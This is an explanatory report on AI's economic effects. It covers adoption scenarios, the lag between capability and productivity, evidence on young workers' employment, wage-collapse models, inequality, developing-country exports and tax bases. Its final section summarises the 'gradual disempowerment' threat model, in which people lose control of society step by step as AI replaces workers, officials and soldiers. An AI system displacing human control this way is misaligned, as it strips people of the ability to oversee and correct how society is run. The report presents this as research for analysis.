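The economists' forecast for machines that outperform people at most work is lower than the model's result for AI that can affect 30% of tasks, mainly because the two treat adoption differently. Korinek and colleagues assume that people will use AI 40% of the time on those tasks by 2030, whereas the economists had to estimate adoption and made a low estimate. The extreme scenario is well outside the economists' 80% range, even for rapid progress. Governments might never consider that scenario if they relied only on the survey, or might think it as likely as the modest one if they relied only on the scenarios.

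### Which observations would tell them apart?

All three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, and Korinek and colleagues found that almost all the divergence comes after 2027. The curves in their paper imply that AI performed about 1.4% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. By January 2027, that share would reach 1.6% in the modest scenario and 2.6% in the extreme one, and surveys could easily miss the difference. The lack of much change in today's employment figures therefore doesn't rule out the extreme scenario.

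The extreme scenario should become visible sooner than the others. The model's simplified equations suggest that growth during 2027 would be a little over 2% in the modest scenario, a little over 3% in the substantial one and around 6% in the extreme one. The first four rows of the table below compare the modest and extreme scenarios, partly using calculations from the paper's equations. The last two rows compare the economists' forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress.

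| Observation | Smaller effect | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth during 2027 | Just over 2% | About 6% |
| Tasks performed with AI, January 2028 | 2% | 7% |
| Tasks performed with AI, January 2029 | 3% | 17% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers, January 2030 | 2.9% | 17.9% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8% | 24% |
| Labour force participation, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 59.3% |

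Growth of 6% would be hard to explain without AI, unless the economy was recovering from a recession. Growth of 3% would be ambiguous, because building data centres also raises GDP and the model doesn't include that spending. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warned in May 2026 that a permanent rise in productivity growth tends to look temporary at first, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Williams* (2026). Telling the modest and substantial scenarios apart could take several years of data.

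Data on AI use might settle the question sooner if researchers agreed on how to measure it. Todd puts AI's share of work tasks at 5.7% at the end of 2025, about four times the model's starting value for mid-2026. Part of the gap arises because the Anthropic Institute's measure excludes tasks on which people rarely use AI. Anyone checking the scenarios against a different survey could therefore mistake a broader definition for faster adoption. The trend within one survey is a better guide. Karger and colleagues gave their respondents an estimate of 3.35% for AI's share of working hours in 2024. If that is comparable with Todd's figure and the share keeps rising by the same amount each year, it will reach about 15% by the end of 2029, already above the 13% that economists expected under moderate progress.

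Unemployment alone could be a misleading measure of AI's effect on jobs. In the extreme scenario, it would stay low if knowledge workers quickly accepted much lower pay, so their wages need watching too. In Warsh's third scenario, unemployment would rise even if AI had replaced hardly anyone. Comparing occupations should help to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a bust. In the Anthropic Institute's model, unemployment rises among knowledge workers but falls among everyone else, because other employers are hiring. In a bust, it would probably rise for electricians and builders as well, while investment and share prices fell. If companies replaced staff with AI to save money during a recession, it might take years to separate the two causes in the statistics.

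Labor force participation is the least useful of these measures before 2030 because the slow and rapid forecasts differ by only 2.2 points. A change in immigration or retirement could hide much of that difference.

Anyone who waits for official figures on 2027 growth before acting will have them in early 2028, about two years before unemployment among knowledge workers reaches 17.9% in the extreme scenario. That is probably enough time to extend unemployment benefits, but a four-year programme to train officials, started then, would finish two years too late.

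## How fast does AI capability show up in jobs and productivity?

A government that waits for AI's effects to appear in official statistics before preparing for them may start too late. How late depends on the lag between AI becoming able to do a kind of work and the statistics showing a change in that work. With earlier technologies, this lag often lasted decades. AI has had little visible effect on jobs or productivity so far, and people disagree about whether its effects will be small or are just delayed.

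### Why useful machines take time to change output

The best-known example is the electrification of factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly electricity changed American manufacturing. Thomas Edison opened a generating station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity began to grow quickly only in the following decade.

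A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power to each machine. The shafts kept turning even if only one machine was in use. Factories that electrified early mostly replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine for repairs without stopping the others.

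Owners had good reasons to wait. Scrapping a steam-powered factory that still worked was expensive, so the new layout spread mainly through new buildings and growing industries. Engineers had to learn how to design for the new layout. Electricity also had to become cheap, which depended partly on how states regulated power companies.

An insurer whose staff use a chatbot to write the same letters a little faster is at roughly the same stage as those early factories. To gain much more, it would have to connect AI to its records, decide which claims AI may settle alone, retrain its staff and agree with regulators on who is liable for mistakes. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) made the same point about complementary investment and added that work can get worse when people rely on AI for tasks it does badly.

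This reorganisation can make productivity look worse before it looks better, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. Suppose 100 workers normally produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year rebuilding the firm's workflow around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10% because national accounts mostly leave out the value of the new workflow. If the 100 workers can then produce 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third. That rise is also misleading, because statisticians never counted the year of rebuilding as an investment. When the economists counted such hidden investments tied to computer hardware and software, they found that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

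The J-curve is hard to test while a technology is young, because we would expect weak productivity both if firms were busy reorganising and if AI didn't help them much.

### The case that slow diffusion gives notice

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case that AI will spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electricity and the internet are "normal" in their sense, so they do expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Their argument goes roughly like this:

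1. AI mostly helps or harms people when someone uses it, not when a laboratory finishes training it.
2. Before that happens, companies have to turn a model into products, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. People and institutions change much more slowly than software does.
3. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are costly, because users want proof of reliability and regulators demand it.
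4. Governments can therefore watch AI succeed and fail in some places before most of society depends on it, and change the rules as they learn.

Narayanan and Kapoor had some evidence for the third step. They and colleagues examined about 50 systems that organisations use to make predictions about people, for purposes such as setting bail, and found that most used regression or other decades-old statistical methods. Driverless cars have also spread city by city, as companies built up a safety record. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

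They also expect people's jobs to change before they disappear. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which the bun grows as the filling shrinks. AI does more of the core task (the filling), while people spend more of their time supervising and checking it (the bun).

If this is right, bookkeepers and labour ministries will have years of notice, and it is reasonable to watch and adapt. The argument is strongest for uses that need many people's cooperation, and much weaker for hacking or AI research inside a laboratory. The second step may also be weakening, because it depends on AI being a tool that organisations have to build into their work. An agent that could take over a whole job might require them to change much less.

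### Test scores and paid work

Narayanan and Kapoor warned that tests exaggerate how useful AI is, since a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions. In 2025, AI did far better on tests than on real work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark of well-defined professional tasks on which AI matched or beat people from the industry nearly half the time. On real freelance projects, the best agent successfully completed only 2.5%.

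That second figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They collected 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game design and data analysis. The average project had taken the freelancer about 29 hours. The researchers gave each AI agent the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's. The index is the share of projects on which the evaluators thought a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Agents often failed in ways that a short test would miss. They delivered corrupted files, left out parts of the job, or drew a house that changed shape from one view to the next.

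On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had succeeded at 41.3% of projects. It reported about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Thirteen months earlier, the best agent had failed almost every project.

Whether 41.3% is enough to change anyone's behaviour depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job and an agent attempts it for $10. The client spends $40 worth of time checking the result and hires the freelancer if it isn't good enough. The expected cost of trying the agent first is:

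10 + 40 + (1 − success rate) × 200

Trying the agent first costs an average of $245 at a success rate of 2.5% and $208 at 21%, so in both cases the client should go straight to the freelancer. At 41.3% the average falls to about $167, and trying the agent first is worthwhile. The break-even point is 25%, so this client would have seen no reason to try the agent until a single new model raised the success rate from 21% to 41.3%. If checking cost $100, the break-even point would be 55%, and the freelancer would still get all the work at 41.3%.

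The index also leaves out much of what employees do. Each project comes with a finished brief, and the index excludes work that involves talking to the client or working on a team. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs.

### What American data show so far

The clearest effects of AI in American statistics are on investment and prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper from November, describes a steep rise in spending on data centres. Prices of memory chips and some other inputs have risen enough to push up overall inflation. Adoption is growing quickly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In Census Bureau survey data, around 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while in surveys of workers, close to half report using it.

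Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think this mostly has causes that predate generative AI. They describe AI's effects on jobs as small and mixed, and expect most of the transition to come later.

Other attempts to detect AI's effect in productivity figures have had uncertain results. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* estimates its effect indirectly, by industry. The main model links AI to higher productivity, but the result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), surveyed executives also reported gains, mainly from new products and higher demand, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones.

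The Budget Lab at Yale University regularly looks for signs that AI is displacing workers. It groups occupations by how many of their tasks AI could speed up significantly, then tracks how many people work in each group and which groups the unemployed come from. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the first results showed little change in either. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an update on 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

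The wave of AI layoffs that many people had feared in 2026 had not appeared by early November. The four-week average of new unemployment claims was then 195,000, which economists at Goldman Sachs called the lowest since records began. Layoffs in September were 1% of payrolls. Hiring was also weak, with employers adding only 29,000 jobs that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026), but unemployment was just 4.2%. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), based on a New York Fed survey of firms in its region, reached a similar conclusion.

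Goldman thinks AI layoffs are only delayed. It expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last about another year, and one of its economists estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman argues that firms automate most during downturns. Four recessions since 1980, most recently in 2020, each reduced the share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerical work, and the share never recovered.

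That history is a good reason not to treat a healthy economy as a full test of AI's effects. But Goldman was already predicting in October 2025 that the damage would appear in the next recession, and that prediction can't be proven wrong until a recession happens.

### The dispute over young workers

Economy-wide averages can hide a large change in a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for such a change in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations into five groups by how much language models could help with or take over their tasks, and compared employment by age.

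Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It rose by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The first version of the paper, published in August 2025, led with a different estimate of 13%, which adjusted for what was happening at each firm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that later improvements to the data made those adjusted estimates more sensitive to the choice of method.

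The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. In occupations where people use it more as an aid, employment is flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers. This distinction relies on Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Base pay has hardly changed.

A gap this size may not show up in national figures. About 57% of the young workers were in the exposed occupations in 2022, so the 21-point difference in growth amounts to 12% of that age group's jobs. That age group is less than a tenth of the sample, which makes the shortfall at most 1.2% of all jobs. Some of the people affected will also have found other work.

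AI may not be the cause of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table shows how that gap, originally 18 percentage points, changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for other explanations.

| Other explanation | Gap after allowing for it |
|---|---|
| Interest rates rose from March 2022 | 18 points |
| Technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic | Slightly under 18 points without those firms |
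| Remote work makes young people harder to employ | 15 points |
| Exposed occupations employ more graduates | 9 points |
| Interest rates, remote work and education together | 8 points, and possibly zero |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation, since the gap kept growing after they peaked. But the study's measure of sensitivity to interest rates predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

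Earlier over-hiring explains part of the decline. During the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

Education is the most troublesome alternative explanation because allowing for it halves the gap. Graduates may have been hurt by something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so allowing for education could also remove part of AI's real effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

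The sample may not represent the country either, because it has few very small firms and too many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government household survey, where it was not clearly different from zero. The difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

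### Denmark and the class of 2026

Payroll records don't show which firms use AI, so for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and customer support. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how adopters and similar non-adopters had fared since ChatGPT's release.

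Two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had made no detectable difference to Danish workers' earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saved at 3%. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark as well. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hadn't cut young people's jobs any more than others had.

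This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, though it isn't conclusive. A firm that hasn't adopted AI might still stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI. Early adopters may also be firms that would have grown anyway. The Danish data end before agents could do much paid work, but that can't fully explain why they differ from the American payroll data, where most of the gap had already opened by 2024.

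Newer American studies disagree as well. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Cleveland Fed, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. They take longer to find new jobs but aren't losing jobs any faster. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying industries.

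Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were entering the job market. This held whether they compared the graduates with recent graduates in earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in summer 2026.

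These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed, so unemployment can stay flat while occupations exposed to AI hire fewer young people and graduates earn less. The monthly survey that Fairlie and Wu used also covers few people in any one age group and occupation, so it could miss a modest effect.

It seems likely that young Americans are finding it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI, and that AI is one of several reasons. The labour economist Guy Berger reaches a similar view in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), but notes that software developers' share of American employment rose over the past year. AI has changed work most in software, so this is some evidence against the view that all exposed jobs will shrink.

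### Is the lag getting shorter?

People have taken up AI faster than factories took up electric motors. Close to half of American workers had tried AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release, while motors supplied less than 5% of factory power after 17 years. People could start using AI without waiting for power stations to be built, and most office workers already had a computer.

Workplaces have started to reorganise too. In the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided their own version and trained people to use it, 93% of workers had used one and 28% did so every day. About 17% of users at workplaces with any initiative of this kind had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output. But even at the best-equipped workplaces, only 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, and 85% of all users put the time they saved into other work. That may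 be why AI has had so little visible effect on hours or pay.

It isn't clear yet whether the *whole* lag is shorter, because it ends only when productivity rises, and that hasn't clearly happened. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve, expect generative AI to raise productivity but warn that the economy has historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies. If AI's lag were ten years, a quarter of the time electricity took, the main gains would arrive around 2032, and the figures for 2026 could look much as they do now.

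Agents could shorten the lag further. An agent that works like a remote contractor can use the email, files and software a firm already has, and a manager can brief it and check its work without reorganising the firm. Early factories that replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor without reorganising gained little, but they were only saving fuel. A firm that replaces a contractor with an agent saves most of the contractor's fee, which could be worth a lot even if nothing else changes.

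New firms could avoid the problem altogether. A start-up can plan around AI from its first day, just as the best electric factories were often new buildings, and take business from firms that can't adapt. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams. Their own payroll sample has few such firms, so it could miss some of this change.

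Most jobs are harder to hand over to AI than a freelance project, though. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, estimated in November that ten people with AI could do much of its analytical work. According to EconoTimes, he thinks meetings, testimony and persuasion are less exposed to automation. He also built a system that wrote a 65-page economics paper in about six hours. Someone still has to check the quality of such work, and Furman judged the paper to be below the standard of a mid-level journal.

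Managers may also keep people on for reasons that have little to do with output. The political writer Richard Hanania lists several, including having someone to share the blame when things go wrong. Competition should weaken these motives, but more slowly in government offices and protected professions than in software.

AI agents seem likely to shorten the lag between capability and use most for work that firms already buy by the project, such as design, translation and small software jobs. In a hospital or a tax office, much of the delay comes from legal limits, liability and lack of trust, which a more capable agent doesn't remove by itself. An agent that rarely made mistakes would help, because it would need less checking and regulators would find it easier to approve.

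### Does quiet data now mean modest effects later?

The lack of large changes in the data so far is good evidence against the fastest forecasts. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. One year later, unemployment was near 4%, though the five-year period runs until 2030. Fairlie and Wu note that OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now.

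Today's figures are much weaker evidence about the long run. Suppose someone thinks modest and large long-run effects are equally likely. They see a 95% chance that the 2026 data will show little effect if the long-run effects are modest, and an 80% chance if those effects are large but slow to arrive. Data showing little effect should then raise their probability of modest effects from 50% to only 54%. If they had expected large effects to be visible by now, and so put the second chance at just 20%, their probability of modest effects should rise to 83%. How much anyone learns from today's figures depends almost entirely on how long they expected the lag to be. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, for example, small and extreme effects look almost the same until 2027.

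The figures are also about older AI. The Danish records end in December 2024, the American payroll data end in June 2026, and most of the analysis in the Federal Reserve staff paper dates from that same month. The first model to complete two in five of the freelance projects came out in November 2026, too late for any of these studies to measure its effects.

Electricity's history doesn't show that large effects must follow from AI. Historians study electricity's long lag because the gains eventually came. Supersonic airliners did little for productivity in their first decade or later, so there was no lag to explain. Someone who expects large effects from AI can always blame missing gains on the J-curve, so the argument needs independent evidence that the technology is becoming more useful. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on paid projects provides it, and is better evidence about the next few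 years than employment figures that mostly describe the use of weaker tools. If agents keep improving at that kind of work and clients still don't buy it, the case for modest effects will be much stronger than it is now.

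## Who would gain and who would lose if machines could do most work?

AI that could do most work would probably raise total income. But most people live mainly on their pay, so whether they gained would depend largely on wages. Automation affects wages in several ways at once:

- Displacement pushes wages down. When machines take over a task, the people who did it compete for the work that is left.
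- Higher productivity pushes wages up. Automated products get cheaper, so customers have more to spend on what people still make.
- Scarcity raises pay for tasks machines can't do. If AI reads scans cheaply, hospitals may find more patients to treat and need more nurses.
- New tasks create jobs that didn't exist before.

New tasks have protected workers well in the past, but they may not protect them from human-level AI. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new jobs mostly recombine old skills. For example, writing instructions for chatbots became a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down and judging the answer. AI that could do each of those steps could do the new job from the start.

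### Why wages could rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Suh's task-based model, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, some tasks are much harder to automate than others, and machines do automated tasks as well as people. If machines can do a share m of tasks, the main equation becomes:

output = A / [m² / K + (1 − m)² / L]

As before, K is machines, L is workers and A is productivity. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. The model starts with machines able to do 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income. The table shows the wages the model implies, with the starting wage set at 100.

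| Tasks machines can do | Starting stock of machines | Twice as many machines | Four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 30% | 67 | 70 | 71 |
| 61% | 100 | 146 | 181 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 | 236 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 255 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 122 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

In the model, wages rise at first because machines free people to concentrate on tasks only people can do. As machines take over more, workers crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually some have to do work that a machine could do, and they can't charge more than the machine costs. Since workers can switch tasks freely, everyone's wage falls to that level. With the starting stock of machines, this happens once machines can do 82% of tasks, even though the other 18% still need people.

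Building more machines delays the fall in wages, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always need people | Output grows about 2% a year and wages keep rising |
| Full automation in 20 years | Machines eventually master even the hardest human task | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; growth settles at 18% |
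| Full automation in five years | The same, but with fewer very hard tasks | Wages collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | AI quickly takes over many tasks, such as office work, but very hard ones remain | Wages collapse early and start to recover around year nine |

The figures of 20 and five years come from a range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, so the order of events is more useful than the dates. In both full-automation scenarios, wages collapse before machines can do everything. In the slower scenario, wages rise first, so people who watched only their pay would get no warning.

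Changing the model's assumptions can make workers better or worse off. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also speeds up innovation, productivity (A) rises and wages can rise with it. Society could also keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that comparative advantage guarantees people some work but not good pay. Some economists expect it to protect workers, because it would always be profitable to leave people the tasks at which machines are least superior. But engines made horses far less valuable, even though horses still have a comparative advantage over them. Korinek expects trust, regulation and unwritten know-how to protect some jobs for a while. Sport, religion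 and care may need people for longer, because customers want a human there.

### A wage ceiling set by the cost of computing

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has a simple rule for where wages would end up. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. The rule is:

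highest long-run wage = computing needed to replace the worker × price of computing

If the computing that could replace an hour of an accountant's work costs $12, no employer has a reason to pay the accountant more than $12 an hour. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because the computing has other valuable uses that keep its price up. For physical work, the cost of replacing a worker also includes energy and machinery.

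Restrepo thinks machines would take over all the work essential to growth, such as energy, logistics and science. People might keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality and crafts. Pay for that work would have a ceiling too, because employers would switch to machines above a certain wage.

Output then grows with computing power while wages level off, so the labour share falls towards zero:

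labour share ≤ human computing / (human computing + machine computing)

Once machines have as much computing capacity as it would take to replace everybody, workers can receive at most half of income, falling to at most 1% when machines have 99 times as much. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and the capacity needed to replace one person at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Just to match eight billion people, the world's capacity would have to grow between 8,000 and 8 million times, which would take roughly 23 to 41 years at its average pace since 2007. Faster construction of data centres would shorten that time, and AI may need much more or less computing than these figures assume.

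Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI. If workers earned less than that in the AI economy, they would be better off leaving to set up an economy without AI, where they could produce as much as they used to.

This need not contradict Korinek and Suh's collapse, because the starting points differ. Restrepo compares against an economy with no computing at all. In the wage table, going from 0% automation to 100% also leaves wages unchanged, at 36. Today's workers start near the top of the first column because they already benefit from machines, so they have much more to lose. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly doubt that workers would gain from going from partial to full automation. The breakaway economy would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both.

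How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate a little at a time and wages adjust gradually. If firms have plenty of computing but are waiting for better algorithms, one breakthrough can cut an occupation's pay almost at once. Workers whose tasks are automated last may earn unusually high wages until that happens. In November 2026, a single new model nearly doubled AI's success on freelance projects, which looks more like a breakthrough than a gradual fall in costs.

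### A smaller share of a larger economy

The economist Alex Tabarrok uses the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario to show how little a falling labour share can cost workers as a group. The share falls from 60% to about 45% by 2030, but output is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, highlights the result:

without AI: 60% × 100 = 60

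with AI: 45.2% × 132.4 = 59.8

Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway. The same reasoning gives the lowest labour share at which they lose nothing:

break-even labour share = 60% × (output without AI / output with AI)

Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) applies this to a ten-year period in which output per person would grow 2% a year without AI. If AI raises growth to 5%, the labour share can fall to 45% before workers lose out, and at 10% growth it can fall to 28%. The first three rows below are Tabarrok's versions of three common views. The last row applies the same method to a labour share of 45% and the 2.5% growth that economists typically forecast.

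| View | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed to make up workers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few workers and adds little output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |
| Ordinary growth with a large fall in the labour share | 2.5% | 45% | 12.1% of GDP |

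Workers lose most when machines replace many people but do the work only slightly more cheaply. Those losses could also be the hardest to remedy, because there would be little extra output to share.

The total also combines large gains for some workers with large losses for others. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that knowledge workers' combined pay is 31% lower than it would be without AI, because fewer of them have jobs and those who do earn 11.5% less. Wages in other occupations are 34% higher. Income from capital is 81% higher, so capital owners receive nearly all of the net gain. The average wage is 10% higher in the main version of the scenario but 9% lower if investment responds more slowly to higher returns.

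Individual losses could be worse than these averages suggest. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. In reality, people who lose their jobs and find new ones typically earn 10–20% less, and the losses are concentrated among those who change occupation.

Tabarrok thinks the adjustment would be easier than the scenario implies, because accountants can retire and young people can train as nurses instead. That could help a lot over ten years but not much by 2030, and it would do little for a 45-year-old accountant with a mortgage. Compensating knowledge workers for their losses would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare.

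Who gains would depend largely on who owns the machines. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports a coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Moving income from wages to shareholders would therefore increase inequality even if total income stayed the same.

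Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation would probably make inequality grow indefinitely, with the descendants of the most patient investors coming to own nearly everything. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* replies that this would happen only if returns on capital stayed high no matter how much capital people accumulated. This objection is strong while production still needs people, but weaker if machines can do everything.

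### Countries that export cheap labour

A national government can tax the people who gain from AI and help those who lose, but no government can do this for the whole world. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) called the challenge most severe for the *global* distribution of income. By then Korinek was also working with the Anthropic Institute.

India exports software services, the Philippines runs call centres and Bangladesh makes clothes, all partly because their workers cost less than workers in rich countries. Restrepo's rule suggests how AI could take away that advantage. Suppose a call-centre worker costs $30 an hour in Ohio and $5 in Manila. AI that costs $8 an hour would replace the American but not the Filipino, and at $2 it would replace both. Low pay might therefore give exporting countries more time, but once AI cost less than their workers, they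 could lose a whole industry, along with the foreign currency that pays for imports such as fuel. Clothing exports are probably safe for longer, because AI has advanced faster in office work than in robotics.

Higher GDP may not help a country's residents if foreigners own the AI. Suppose AI raises output from 100 to 132, but the extra 32 goes to companies abroad. Unless the government can tax those companies, residents still have an income of 100, so those who gain can't fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among residents is the same whether such gains go to foreigners or to AI systems acting for themselves.

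People in countries that produce no AI could still gain as consumers. Good, cheap medical advice, for example, would be worth more where doctors are scarce. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They oppose making economic growth a goal, and argue that a few companies in rich countries already capture most of AI's value while people in poorer countries do insecure data work. The gains and harms could both be large, and nobody has a good estimate of the net effect on any particular country.

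### Tax systems built on wages

Rich countries raise most of their revenue from labour income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that this source could shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. If wages are 60 and capital income is 40, it collects 24. In the extreme scenario, output would rise to 132, with wages still at 60 and capital income at 72. The government would then collect 28.8, which is more money but a smaller share of the economy. If output rose only to 105 and the labour share fell to 45%, revenue would fall to 22.8 while more people needed help.

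Programmes that rely on payroll taxes are more exposed, because they receive no revenue from the growth in capital income. American federal payroll taxes raise about 6% of GDP. A consumption tax would also apply to spending by capital owners, but according to TaxProf Blog's *Korinek and Lockwood on Public Finance in the Age of AI*, AI could eventually erode that revenue too.

### Would people lose political influence?

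Workers have influence partly because others need them. Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a strike can stop a firm from operating. According to *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. They argue that people could lose control over society little by little, without AI suddenly seizing power:

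1. AI replaces people as workers, officials and soldiers because it is better or cheaper.
2. Firms and states no longer need healthy, educated and contented people in order to prosper.
3. Competition punishes those that leave decisions to people when AI can make them faster.
4. Economic, political and cultural losses reinforce one another until people can't reverse them.

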